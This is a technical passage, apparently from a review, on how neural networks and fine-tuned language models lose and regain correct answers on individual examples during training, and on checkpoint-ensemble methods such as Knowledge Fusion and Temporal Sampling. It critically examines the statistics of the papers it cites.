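The first test used a model with about 9 million weights that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the tokens by position, such as hundreds and tens, because the model learned the positions at different times. It did not isolate the tokens that involved a carry, which made up 51% of the best cluster, compared with 97% with POLCA. The last column below gives the share of clusters whose main change came after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off.

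| What the researchers clustered | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a late change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss change split by individual weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss change split by random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| Loss change split by POLCA's directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The comparison with ordinary loss somewhat favors POLCA. It clusters the tokens once for each of up to 50 directions, and the table reports the best result, so it has many more chances to find a cluster full of carries. The other two splits also had many chances, so comparing POLCA with them is fairer. Random directions did almost as well on carrying, so the splitting seems to matter more for that result than the choice of directions, though the choice made a large difference for late changes.

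"Breakthrough" may also be too strong a word for some of these changes. The measure finds the point where a curve bends most sharply, and even a gradual curve has one. A late bend shows that something changed while the overall loss was flat, but not that it changed suddenly. Only the shape of the curve can show that, and several of the published curves do drop steeply.

The same method worked on English. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model with 40 million weights on Wikipedia and obtained 26 usable directions. In 22 of them, at least one cluster had a simple grammatical description, such as tokens that follow a comma. One cluster consisted of places where "to" or "from" comes after the first clause of a sentence. A useful comparison would be how many random groups of tokens can be described as simply.

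In another direction, the loss on one cluster rose when the loss on another fell, and the falls were generally larger than the rises. One cluster contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France", and the other contained similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. This looks like an opposing signal in grammar, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Rosenfeld co-wrote both papers.

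POLCA is of limited use for explaining oscillation because it is designed to keep only lasting improvements. It discards directions in which the average loss rises over the whole of training, since these tend to reflect back-and-forth movement, and within each remaining direction it discards the tokens whose loss rises. In the addition experiment, this removed almost half of the tokens per direction. The evidence is also observational, so showing that a direction holds the skill of carrying would require undoing the movement along it and checking that the model stops carrying but still adds single digits correctly.

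### When accuracy falls and the loss stands still

Predicted labels can also change more than the loss does, because they depend only on which score is highest, not on how much higher it is. Suppose a network with ten classes gives one class a score of 0.001 for each image and the others 0. If that class is always the right one, accuracy is 100% and the average loss is 2.3017. If it is always a wrong one, accuracy is 0% and the average loss is 2.3027, a difference in loss too small to see on a normal plot.

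Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, found that something similar can happen in networks whose starting weights are very small. Accuracy first rises quickly, then falls, and recovers much later. It falls before the loss has noticeably changed, and is lowest at about the time the loss starts to drop.

This oscillation has a precise explanation in networks without nonlinear steps, which just multiply the input by one matrix of weights after another. Such a network's scores are a sum of patterns, some stronger in the training data than others. In a network with two layers and tiny starting weights, a pattern of strength $s$ grows on average in proportion to $\sinh(2s\tau)$, where $\tau$ is training time. Early on, this is nearly the same as $2s\tau$, so a pattern twice as strong is twice as large. All the patterns are then present in the right proportions, and the network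 classifies as well as it will at the end of training. Later the growth becomes exponential. For strengths of 2 and 1, the ratio between the two patterns is 2.0 at $\tau = 0.01$ and about 55 at $\tau = 2$. The strongest pattern now dominates the scores, and images that depend on weaker patterns get the wrong label. Their labels become correct again once the strongest pattern has reached its final size and the others catch up.

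In the most extreme case, the network learns a table that assigns each input an output picked at random. Some outputs belong to several inputs and others to only one, so the patterns differ in strength. Gusev and colleagues prove that for large enough networks and small enough starting weights, accuracy gets arbitrarily close to 100%, then to 0%, and then returns to 100% and stays there. If every output belongs to exactly one input, all the patterns are equally strong, and accuracy in the two-layer network never falls.

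The proofs don't cover ordinary nonlinear networks, but the experiments do, and they change one thing at a time:

- **Starting weights.** A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 showed no marked fall when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.004. At 0.0001, accuracy rose, dropped back almost to guessing, and rose again. Accuracy on test images followed the same course.
- **Depth.** Purely linear networks with two or three layers showed the fall on MNIST. A network with one layer did not, even with far smaller starting weights, although all three could represent the same classifiers.
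- **Output biases.** Giving each class an adjustable constant that adds to its score suppressed the fall in a nonlinear network on MNIST. Adding such constants to the hidden layer did not.

These are causal tests of the conditions for the fall, but the account of what happens inside a nonlinear network is less certain. Near the low point, an MNIST network assigned nearly all test digits to very few labels, and a small share of its internal units largely determined its output. This is consistent with a few patterns swamping the others, but it doesn't show that the cause is the same as in linear networks. The reliance on a few labels also resembles the early overuse of labels such as "keyboard" in the network of Fröhlich and colleagues, who did not use tiny starting weights.

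This may not affect normal training often. PyTorch, a popular software library for neural networks, would by default give the second layer of that CIFAR-10 network starting weights with a standard deviation of about 0.017, which is 170 times the value that produced the deep fall. The fall also involves a large part of the dataset at once, so it is visible in a plot of accuracy. Gusev and colleagues distinguish it from forgetting events for this reason. They mention a case more like the antique cars, from experiments that Johannes Schneider published in 2025, in which accuracy on groups of atypical examples fell during training and later recovered.

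### Large steps

If overshooting drives many of the swings, a higher learning rate should produce more of them. In *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, Poli and Yilmaz (2026) trained 11 kinds of model on five small datasets with 39 learning rates between 0.01 and 3, using full-batch gradient descent and 200 random starting points for each combination. At low rates, a small neural network's average training accuracy rose steadily to a high level. At high rates, it often rose quickly, suddenly fell, and settled at a lower level.

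Some simpler models oscillated strongly, including regularised logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. Large steps are therefore enough to make accuracy swing, even in a model with no layers where sensitivity could build up. In some cases the swings eventually stopped, but accuracy stayed low.

Surprisingly, these swings appear in an average over 200 starting points. If each run oscillated with its own timing, the highs of some would cancel the lows of others and the average would be fairly flat, so the runs must have risen and fallen at largely the same times. Poli and Yilmaz did not investigate why, but they suggest it may be because every run starts near the same point, with all weights close to zero. If so, some of the switching in the first few hundred steps may recur at similar times in every run, unlike the differences between finished networks, which Jordan found to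 be almost random. Poli and Yilmaz report accuracy for whole datasets, so their results don't show whether the same examples switch each time.

The survey compares separate runs, whereas *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) describes stochastic training runs in which the researchers raised the learning rate, cut the batch size to 8, or increased momentum partway through. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. Each of these changes lowers the curvature at which training becomes unstable. When this limit dropped below the current curvature, the loss rose sharply, and training then settled again near the new limit. This shows that steps that are too large can destabilize stochastic training as well as full-batch descent, though the researchers measured the total loss and not the loss on single examples.

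A high learning rate can also deepen a temporary loss of knowledge without being its only cause. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), language models learn new facts during fine-tuning, and their accuracy on old facts collapses and then recovers. The collapse was deeper at higher learning rates. Its lowest point came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts each time, even though the number of steps to reach it varied by a factor of three across learning rates and batch sizes. The paper's simplified model assumes infinitely small steps, which rules out overshooting, but it also predicts a collapse that reverses as the new facts are learned. Smaller steps would make such a collapse shallower but, if this model is right, would not prevent it.

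## Are test examples forgotten even when test accuracy keeps rising?

Most of the lapses that Daga and Ramu recorded ended within an epoch or two, but a network can also lose a correct answer permanently. Losing enough of them would lower test accuracy, the usual sign of overfitting, but this rarely happens in modern image classifiers. Stern and colleagues argue that these networks still overfit, but only on some kinds of image, while gains on other images keep test accuracy rising. They call this local overfitting.

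### The forget fraction

To measure local overfitting, the researchers use the forget fraction, the share of test examples that the network gets right at epoch $e$ and wrong at the final epoch, $E$:

$$F_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i(e)\,\bigl(1 - c_i(E)\bigr)$$

The change in accuracy from an epoch to the end of training is the share of test examples gained minus the share forgotten, called the forget fraction. In ordinary overfitting, the forget fraction of some epoch is larger than its gained share, so accuracy is lower at the end than it was at that epoch. In local overfitting, the network also forgets examples, but the gained share is at least as large as the forget fraction at every epoch, so accuracy is never higher than at the end. For example, a network that gets 70 of 100 test images right at epoch 80 and 78 at the end may have gained 13 and lost 5. The forget fraction of epoch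 80 is then 5%, but the accuracy curve shows only an improvement.

Stern and colleagues set too low a threshold when they treat any forget fraction above zero as a sign of forgetting. Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 networks differed on about 4.2% of the test images because of random variation between runs. If we treated one of these networks as an earlier checkpoint and another as the final one, the forget fraction would be about 2.1%, although neither network had forgotten anything. Better evidence would be a forget fraction that grows under conditions that encourage overfitting, or errors on examples that the network had classified correctly for a long time.

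### Larger networks, less data and long-held answers

Larger networks can fit more of the peculiarities of their training data, so they should forget more. Stern and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with three sizes of ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks. The small, base and large versions had similar accuracies (83.21%, 83.31% and 82.92%), but the forget fraction increased with size. The forget fraction can't exceed the final error rate, but that rate was about 17% for all three networks, so differences in error rate don't explain why the larger ones forgot more.

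The researchers also trained ResNet-18 on between 10% and 90% of the CIFAR-100 training images. The forget fraction was clearly highest with 10%, again as expected from overfitting. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a network trained on so few images makes more errors at the end, so more examples could count as forgotten.

Stern and Weinshall (2024), in *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, examined a network's earlier predictions for test images it got wrong after training on clean labels. The network had classified a large share of these images correctly for more than a quarter of the training. Many of them were last classified correctly within the same 50 epochs. The researchers concluded that the earlier correct predictions were not random.

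The network's predictions may never have been stable for the test images it classified correctly and later got wrong. Jordan's test image 776 was classified correctly in 36% of runs. An image that behaved the same way from epoch to epoch would be classified correctly for about a third of training and would usually end up wrong. Guessing doesn't explain the earlier correct predictions, because a guess among 100 classes is right only 1% of the time.

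The shared timing is better evidence, but it too has another possible explanation. In the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet runs (TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet), the learning rate fell gradually towards zero. As the steps shrink, predictions that had been switching between right and wrong stop changing. The images whose predictions end up wrong would then all have their last correct prediction at around that time. If this explains the timing, the same records should show that images whose predictions had been switching but end up right have their last *wrong* prediction in the same span of epochs.

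### Double descent over epochs

Forgetting is easiest to see when some of the training labels are wrong. Test error may then fall, rise and fall again, a pattern known as double descent over epochs. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) credits Nakkiran and colleagues with first reporting it in 2019, and shows it on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. The error rises while the network is memorising the wrong labels.

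The pattern depends on the amount of label noise and the size of the network. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), test error fell steadily at every network width without added label noise. With 10% wrong labels, wide networks showed strong double descent, and the first low point in test error was lower than the second, so early stopping gave the best result. With 2.5% to 5% wrong labels, the same networks reached their lowest test error at the end of training.

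*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) explains the shape as the sum of two simpler curves. If two parts of the error each fall and then rise, but reach their minimums at different epochs, their total can fall, rise and fall again.

When test accuracy dips and then rises again, the accuracy curve doesn't show whether the network has relearned the images it lost or learned different ones. Stern and colleagues followed individual test images while training on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with 20% wrong labels. Most of the images gained in the second rise were ones the network had also got wrong before the dip, and it never relearned many of the images it lost during the dip.

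Suppose a network gets 60 of 100 test images right at its first peak, 48 at the bottom of the dip and 61 at the end. The same accuracy curve can result from different amounts of forgetting. If the network recovered all 12 lost images and gained one new one, the forget fraction of the first peak would be zero. If it recovered only 3 and gained 10 others, the forget fraction would be 9%.

The researchers conclude that the network learns difficult but useful patterns from correctly labelled images while it memorises the wrong labels, and that accuracy rises or falls depending on which has the larger effect. They report that during the second rise, correctly labelled images outnumbered mislabelled ones among the training images that still had a high loss. This is weak support, because the training set had four correct labels for every wrong one. In the runs with wrong labels, they also raised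 the learning rate again every 40 epochs, which can temporarily lower accuracy by itself, so memorisation may not account for the whole dip.

A network may also start misclassifying an example while keeping some of the information needed to classify it correctly. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) fitted a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to a network's internal values. Measured against the correct labels, the probe was more accurate than the network's own output, and its test accuracy levelled off while the network's fell. Part of the problem was therefore how the network used its internal values to choose a label, although other measurements suggested that the values themselves were also getting worse. Without label noise, double descent disappeared. Stern and colleagues still found forgetting in networks trained on clean labels, but less of it.

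### A theory for linear networks

Stern, Yaacoby and Weinshall (2024) show in *On Local Overfitting and Forgetting in Deep Neural Networks* that a network can permanently lose a right answer without wrong labels or overshooting. This could explain forgetting in clean data, which has no wrong labels, and lasting losses, which overshooting explains less well than temporary swings. They study deep linear networks, which Gusev and colleagues' proofs also cover. With two classes, the network's weight matrices combine into a single row of weights $w$, and the sign of the score $w \cdot x$ determines the predicted class for an input $x$.

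The theory describes each input by its position along the directions in which the data vary most, known as principal components. After $n$ steps of gradient descent, the weight along direction $j$ is approximately

$$w_j^{(n)} \approx \rho_j^{\,n}\, w_j^{(0)} + (1-\rho_j^{\,n})\, w_j^{\text{opt}}, \qquad \rho_j = 1 - \eta\, s_j D$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $D$ is the number of layers, $s_j$ measures how strongly the data vary in that direction, and $w_j^{\text{opt}}$ is the best weight for the training set as a whole. The network learns the weights for strong directions first, because $\rho_j$ is smaller for them and its powers shrink faster.

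Suppose there are two directions, with $\rho$ equal to 0.9 and 0.99. The weights start at zero, and their best values are 1 and −2. A test example has the value 1 in both directions and belongs to the positive class. Its score is about 0.46 after 10 steps, which is correct, but about −0.27 after 100 steps, which is wrong. The prediction changes only once, at around step 69. Learning the weaker direction improves the overall fit to the training data but makes the prediction for this example wrong.

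The theory predicts that, among images that are forgotten, those dominated by the strongest directions will be forgotten sooner. To compare this with a real network, the researchers built linear classifiers for CIFAR-100 that used only the first $k$ directions and increased $k$ step by step. They listed the test images that these classifiers got right at some $k$ but wrong when using every direction. Early in training, about a sixth of the images that a deep network would go on to forget were also on this list.

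The researchers call the correlation significant, but an overlap of one sixth is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. If the list contained a sixth of all test images, a random selection would overlap with it just as much. The formal part of the theory also defines a forgotten example as one the network classified correctly at its random starting weights, when correct answers are luck. But the forget fraction mainly matters for answers that a network learned partway through training.

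### Knowledge Fusion

If networks forget useful things, combining earlier checkpoints with the final one should bring some of them back. Stern and colleagues' method for doing this is called Knowledge Fusion:

1. Save a checkpoint after every epoch and run all of them on a validation set.
2. Calculate the forget fraction of every epoch and choose the epoch with the highest, $A$.
3. Average the probabilities predicted by the checkpoints from epochs $A-1$, $A$ and $A+1$, which makes the result less dependent on one epoch.
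4. Mix this average, $p_A$, with the final network's probabilities, $p$, using $\varepsilon p_A + (1-\varepsilon)p$. Try every weight $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy.
5. Treat the mixture as the new final predictor and look for the epoch that gets the most of its remaining errors right. Repeat until validation accuracy stops improving.

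For example, the final network might give a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.15 for truck, while the earlier checkpoints average 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the mixture is 0.49, 0.375 and 0.135, so the prediction changes from dog to cat.

A mixture runs several networks for every prediction. Using 5% to 10% of the checkpoints gives nearly the full benefit, but for a run of 200 epochs that is still 10 to 20 networks. A mixture needs much less computation if a developer fine-tunes only the last layers of an existing network, because the checkpoints then share all the earlier layers. In that setting, fusion raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 61.7% to 65.24%.

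Otherwise, a developer can use distillation to turn the mixture into one network. A new network, the student, learns to reproduce the mixture's probabilities as well as the training labels. Its loss is

$$\alpha\, T^2\, \text{KL}(\hat{p}_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \hat{p}_{\text{student}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{cross-entropy}$$

The first term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and the second is the ordinary loss on the labels. The scores are divided by the temperature $T$ before the softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, but 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 at 2.5, the value the researchers used. The student therefore learns more about which wrong classes the teacher gives higher probabilities. With $\alpha = 0.9$, most of the weight is on matching the teacher.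 Distillation needs a second training run, but the student takes no more computation to run than the original network.

The table shows ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-100. In the second column, the training labels have 40% asymmetric noise, which means that 40% of them are wrong and the errors follow a fixed rule. For example, all the mislabelled maples might be labelled "oak". The test labels are clean in both columns.

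| Method | Clean labels | 40% asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, best epoch | 78.85% | 49.95% |
| Checkpoints from the end of training | 78.42% | 58.5% |
| Equally spaced checkpoints | 78.21% | 59.9% |
| Knowledge Fusion | 79.36% | 63.37% |
| Knowledge Fusion, distilled | 80.29% | 63.4% |
| Independent networks | 82.13% | 55.18% |
| Independent networks, distilled | 79.93% | 56.84% |

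### Does fusion recover forgotten knowledge?

Stern and colleagues take these gains as confirmation that models forget useful information late in training. But an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, usually beats its members when they make different errors. The way Knowledge Fusion selects checkpoints makes the two explanations hard to separate. A checkpoint with a high forget fraction correctly classifies many examples that the final network gets wrong. Any second network that did this would be useful in an ensemble, whether or not the final network had forgotten anything. Either explanation could also account for the finding that fusion helped the large ConvNeXt by 1.04 points, the base version by 0.26 and the small one not at all.

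On clean CIFAR-100, fusion gained only 0.51 points. The standard errors are 0.32 and 0.17, so the difference could be noise. Averaging the final network's predictions over several altered copies of each picture needs no earlier checkpoints and takes much less compute than training five or so independent networks. This reached 79.21%, practically the same as fusion. It helped much less on TinyImageNet, where it reached 65.67%, compared with 68.33% for fusion and 65.30% for the single network.

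Comparing fusion with equally spaced checkpoints helps show whether fusion benefits from choosing checkpoints that classify forgotten examples correctly. With 40% wrong labels, equally spaced checkpoints achieved about three quarters of fusion's gain. The true share may be higher, because Stern and colleagues' 2024 paper reported the same 59.9% accuracy for equally spaced checkpoints but a lower 62.1% for fusion. The later paper also gives 56.19% for fusion in another table, apparently for the same setting, and doesn't explain the difference.

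On clean CIFAR-100, equally spaced checkpoints reached 79.17% in the 2024 paper, and fusion reached 79.13%. On ImageNet, the better of the two simple checkpoint ensembles came within about 0.1 points of fusion for three of the four networks tested. For the fourth, a transformer called ViT, fusion was 0.81 points ahead. Fusion was more dependable, because the simple ensemble that did well varied from network to network. However, fusion tunes its weights on validation data, while the simple ensembles weight every checkpoint equally. A fairer test of fusion's rule for selecting checkpoints would tune the weights for equally spaced checkpoints too.

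### Borrowing checkpoints from another run

If an earlier checkpoint helps by restoring what its own network lost, it should help that network more than it helps a network from a different run. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for another purpose in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation from Model Checkpoints*. They combined a finished network with a checkpoint from halfway through either the same training run or a separate one.

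| Networks combined | CIFAR-100, WRN-40-2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | TinyImageNet, WRN-40-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finished network | 76.53% | 73.41% | 57.61% |
| Finished network and halfway checkpoint, same run | 76.29% | 73.23% | 60.33% |
| Finished network and halfway checkpoint, separate runs | 76.90% | 74.28% | 61.53% |
| Two finished networks, separate runs | 79.44% | 76.92% | 62.81% |

The checkpoint from a separate run helped more than one from the same run in all three cases. On CIFAR-100, the same-run checkpoint slightly lowered accuracy, though the researchers did not choose it for its forget fraction or tune its weight. These results suggest that differences between networks matter more than restoring answers one network has lost. They don't rule out forgetting that happens in every run, because a checkpoint from another run could also restore the forgotten answers.

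Distillation may also account for some of the rise from 79.36% to 80.29%. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2022) lists learning from a network's own earlier checkpoints, and from ensembles, among the established ways to improve a model. Stern and colleagues' tables don't include a student taught by the single finished network, so we can't tell how much of the rise distillation alone would have produced.

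The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that halfway checkpoints are good teachers for a different reason. A smaller network reached 72.76% accuracy when its teacher was a WRN-40-2 checkpoint that had an accuracy of only 62.99%. It reached about the same accuracy, 72.68%, with the finished network as its teacher. They argue that a finished network is too confident and no longer gives useful probabilities to other classes, whereas a halfway checkpoint might still give "people" some probability for a picture of a man driving a car. Ensembles that included a halfway checkpoint were also better teachers than two finished networks, and it made almost no difference whether the checkpoint came from the same run. Later training may well have removed useful information about other plausible classes, but not necessarily right answers.

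### What changes with wrong labels

The best evidence for going back to earlier checkpoints comes from training with noisy labels. With 40% asymmetric noise, distilled fusion beat distilled independent networks by 6.6 points. Both students were trained by distillation, so the difference must come from their teachers. Under asymmetric noise, the independent networks all memorise the same wrong label for maples, so averaging them can't remove the error. Earlier checkpoints can correct it because they come from before the network had memorised most of those labels.

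On TinyImageNet, where the researchers spread the wrong labels randomly over all the other classes, the order was reversed. With 20% wrong labels, independent networks reached 64.22% accuracy, compared with 62.22% for fusion and 62.04% after distillation. The independent networks were also ahead with 40% wrong labels. According to the abstract, distilled fusion outperforms independent ensembles when there is label noise, but in these tables it does so only on CIFAR-100. Random wrong labels may make the networks' errors less consistent, so that averaging cancels some of them, but the difference in dataset could also explain the reversal.

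*Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) offers an explanation for the gains that does not depend on recovering right answers. It argues that ensembles and averaged weights fit correctly labelled examples better and memorise fewer wrong labels, which delays the harm from overfitting. In this account, the mixture mainly suppresses errors that the final network has added. That is hard to distinguish from recovering right answers, because an error caused by memorising a wrong label can replace an answer that used to be right.

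Fusion also helped on CIFAR-100N, where people mislabeled about 40% of the images. It raised accuracy from 54.53% to 63%, compared with 60.38% for equally spaced checkpoints, and distillation raised it to 64.12%. These gains are useful to developers with unreliable labels, whatever the explanation.

The peer-reviewed journal version of Stern and colleagues' paper came out in 2026, but the published forget fractions come from overlapping papers by one research group, and there is no well-known independent replication. A replication that trained many networks with different seeds could also separate forgetting from ordinary disagreement between networks. If late training makes networks forget certain images, then in most runs the mid-training checkpoints should get those images right and the finished network should get them wrong. If the errors are ordinary disagreement, different finished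 networks will get different images wrong.

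## Do language models trade solved questions for new ones during fine-tuning?

The forget fractions above come from image classifiers, but the same tracking works for a language model once a program grades its answers. In a mathematics benchmark, the model writes out a solution to each problem, and the program compares its final result with a reference answer. Each question then has a 1 or a 0 at every checkpoint, as an image does, so anyone with the saved checkpoints can calculate the gained and lost shares.

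Two kinds of error can distort these shares. A checkpoint's answers vary between attempts because its words are sampled randomly, and the grading program may miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Either error can make an answer seem to go from right to wrong although the model hasn't lost any ability.

The hidden breakthroughs that Kangaslahti and colleagues found occur during pretraining. Fine-tuning follows and takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes solutions like the successful ones more likely.

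### Losses behind a rising score

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, compared 13 fine-tuned models with their starting models. OpenR1-7B, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights and extra training in mathematical reasoning, scored 56.6% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Its starting model scored 42.5%. But on 9.2% of all the questions, the starting model was right and OpenR1-7B was wrong.

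OpenR1-7B's score rose by 14.1 points even though 9.2% of the questions went from solved to unsolved, so 14.1 + 9.2 = 23.3% must have gone the other way. The model lost about two questions for every five it gained. In total, 32.5% of the questions changed status, more than twice the improvement in the score.

Averaged over three benchmarks, each of the 13 models lost between 6.1% and 16.0% of the questions. Li and colleagues describe these losses as happening despite better overall performance, but the two models with the highest averages scored lower than their starting models on all three benchmarks, so they had to lose some questions. The four largest models, with 32 billion weights each, are clearer examples because they improved on every benchmark and still lost between 6.1% and 7.3% of the questions. When such losses occur between two released versions of a product, they are called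 negative flips, and users may notice them.

### Solved at some checkpoint, wrong at the last

Comparing only the first and last models misses any question that the model learns and then loses. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models themselves on 4,000 problems, each once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning, and saved eight checkpoints from each run. They ran every checkpoint with greedy decoding, which removes random word choices by always selecting the most likely next token.

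A question counts as ever solved if at least one of the eight checkpoints answered it correctly. The share of questions lost by the end, which the researchers call the temporal forgetting score, is the ever-solved share minus the final accuracy. The table shows the results for the general-purpose model with 7 billion weights. The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the lost share divided by the final error rate.

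| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Final accuracy | Ever solved | Lost by the end | Lost, as a share of final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | Reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% | 32% |
| OlympiadBench | Supervised | 40.1% | 55.8% | 15.7% | 26% |
| MATH-500 | Reinforcement learning | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% | 60% |
| MATH-500 | Supervised | 69.8% | 86.6% | 16.8% | 56% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Reinforcement learning | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% | 62% |
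| GPQA-Diamond | Supervised | 25.3% | 81.4% | 56.1% | 75% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 6.4% to 56.1% for all the models on these benchmarks and calls it a share of "final errors", but by the paper's definition it is a share of all questions. As shares of final errors, the same results would range from about 17% to 75%.

The top figure of 56.1% looks dramatic, but it comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. The model's final accuracy there was 25.3%, which is what guessing would achieve. Suppose a model guessed independently at each of the eight checkpoints. It would be wrong at the last one with a probability of 3/4, and right at one or more of the other seven with a probability of $1 - (3/4)^7$, or about 0.87. The share of questions "lost by the end" would then be

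$$\frac{3}{4}\left(1 - \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{7}\right) \approx 65\%$$

A model that knew nothing at any point would therefore score higher than the headline figure. The real model's guesses probably weren't independent, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and will often pick the same option, and this would lower the score expected from guessing. The other five GPQA-Diamond scores, from 38.9% to 52.0%, are also within the range that guessing could produce.

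OlympiadBench and MATH-500 are better evidence because their answers are mostly numbers or formulas, which are hard to guess. Across all six runs, the models lost between 15.0% and 19.0% of the questions on OlympiadBench and between 6.4% and 29.8% on MATH-500. These percentages still depend on how many checkpoints the researchers saved, because each one is another chance to solve a question once. If a model had a 30% chance of solving a problem at each checkpoint, the problem would count as lost 64% of the time, even though the model never got worse at it. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because a small change in the weights can alter an early token, and the rest of the solution may then change too.

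Distinguishing a real decline from such near-ties requires checking whether the success rate on a problem falls. Li and colleagues randomly sampled 64 answers from each checkpoint for every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The success rates on individual problems rose and fell over training. With 64 answers, a success rate of 30% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a fall from 30% to 10% would be hard to explain by chance. However, the benchmark has only 30 problems.

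### Drawing answers from several checkpoints

If the final model has lost answers that earlier checkpoints had, a developer can ask the earlier checkpoints too. Li and colleagues call this Temporal Sampling. Instead of drawing all $k$ attempts at a problem from the final model, they take one from the latest checkpoint, one from the checkpoint before it, and so on through $t$ checkpoints, then start again. The number of attempts stays the same. If checkpoint $j$ solves a problem with probability $r_j$ and makes $k_j$ of the attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

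$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{t} (1 - r_j)^{k_j}$$

They tested this on a model they had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, sampling 64 attempts per problem from either the final checkpoint alone or all eight checkpoints.

| How the answers count | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 64 is right | +19 points | +13 points | +4 points |
| The most common answer is right | +8 points | +7 points | +7 points |
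| The answer that a scoring model rates highest is right | +7 points | +8 points | +1 point |

The paper gives each gain as "more than" the number shown. On AIME 2024, five attempts spread across the checkpoints succeeded as often as 64 attempts from the final model.

The largest gains, in the first row, say little about forgetting, because variety helps on this measure even if every model is equally good. For example, one model might solve problem A half the time and never solve B, while another does the reverse. Two attempts from the first model solve A 75% of the time and B never, an average of 37.5%. One attempt from each model solves either problem half the time. The advantage is general. If $k$ is a multiple of $t$, then

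$$\prod_{j=1}^{t} (1 - r_j)^{k/t} \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} (1 - r_j)^{k}$$

The left side is the chance that every attempt fails when the attempts are spread evenly over the models. The right side is the average chance of failure when a single model makes all the attempts. Spreading the attempts is therefore at least as good as relying on a typical model, whether the models are checkpoints of one run or unrelated. As with Knowledge Fusion, a gain from combining checkpoints doesn't prove that the last checkpoint had forgotten anything.

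The gains in the second row are more useful, because a developer can find the most common answer without knowing which one is right. But they are small, since 8 points on 30 problems is two or three problems. Li and colleagues also compared three checkpoints with a mixture of three different models, and the checkpoints scored 4 to 9 points higher under majority voting. However, the other two models in the mixture may have been weaker at these problems. Three finished models from separate runs of the same fine-tuning would be a fairer comparison.

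Storing eight full copies of a model takes a lot of storage. The method also worked with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged, so each checkpoint is much smaller.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compare a model's answers to multiple-choice questions before and after a stage of training, and try to remove guessing from the count. Their correction assumes the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. Wrong guesses are then $k-1$ times as common as lucky ones. If accuracy is $a$, a fraction $1-a$ of the answers are wrong, so $(1-a)/(k-1)$ are lucky guesses.

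A question counts as lost by chance if a lucky guess before training becomes a wrong answer afterwards. With a later accuracy of $b$, and assuming that the guesses before and after are independent, the expected share is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b)$$

Chance-adjusted forgetting is the lost share minus the share of questions expected to be lost by chance, with negative results set to zero. The share expected to be gained by chance is the same, so the correction normally lowers gains and losses by equal amounts.

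The paper illustrates this with four-option questions on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. If no wrong answers became right, 10% of the answers went from right to wrong. Lucky guesses made up 0.2/3 = 6.7% of the earlier answers, and 30% of those, or 2% of all questions, would be wrong later. Subtracting this 2% from the 10% gives a chance-adjusted forgetting of 8%. The paper gives "about 6%", which doesn't follow from its formula.

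More seriously, the formula treats a lucky guess as no more likely to turn wrong than any other right answer. Suppose a model reliably answers the same 73.3% of questions both times and guesses on the other 26.7%, scoring 80% each time. It will be right the first time and wrong the second on 26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 5% of the questions, but the formula subtracts only 1.3%. The remaining 3.7% looks like forgetting, even though the model can still reliably answer the same questions. The error is smaller if the model tends to repeat its guesses, but adjusted losses of a few percent may still be largely chance.

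### What each stage of training gains and loses

Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to about 30 pairs of models on 12 benchmarks. The table gives the lowest and highest corrected overall results for each stage.

| Stage of training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Learning to follow instructions | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
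| Reasoning training, from a pretrained model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training, from an instruction-following model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training, from an instruction-following model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

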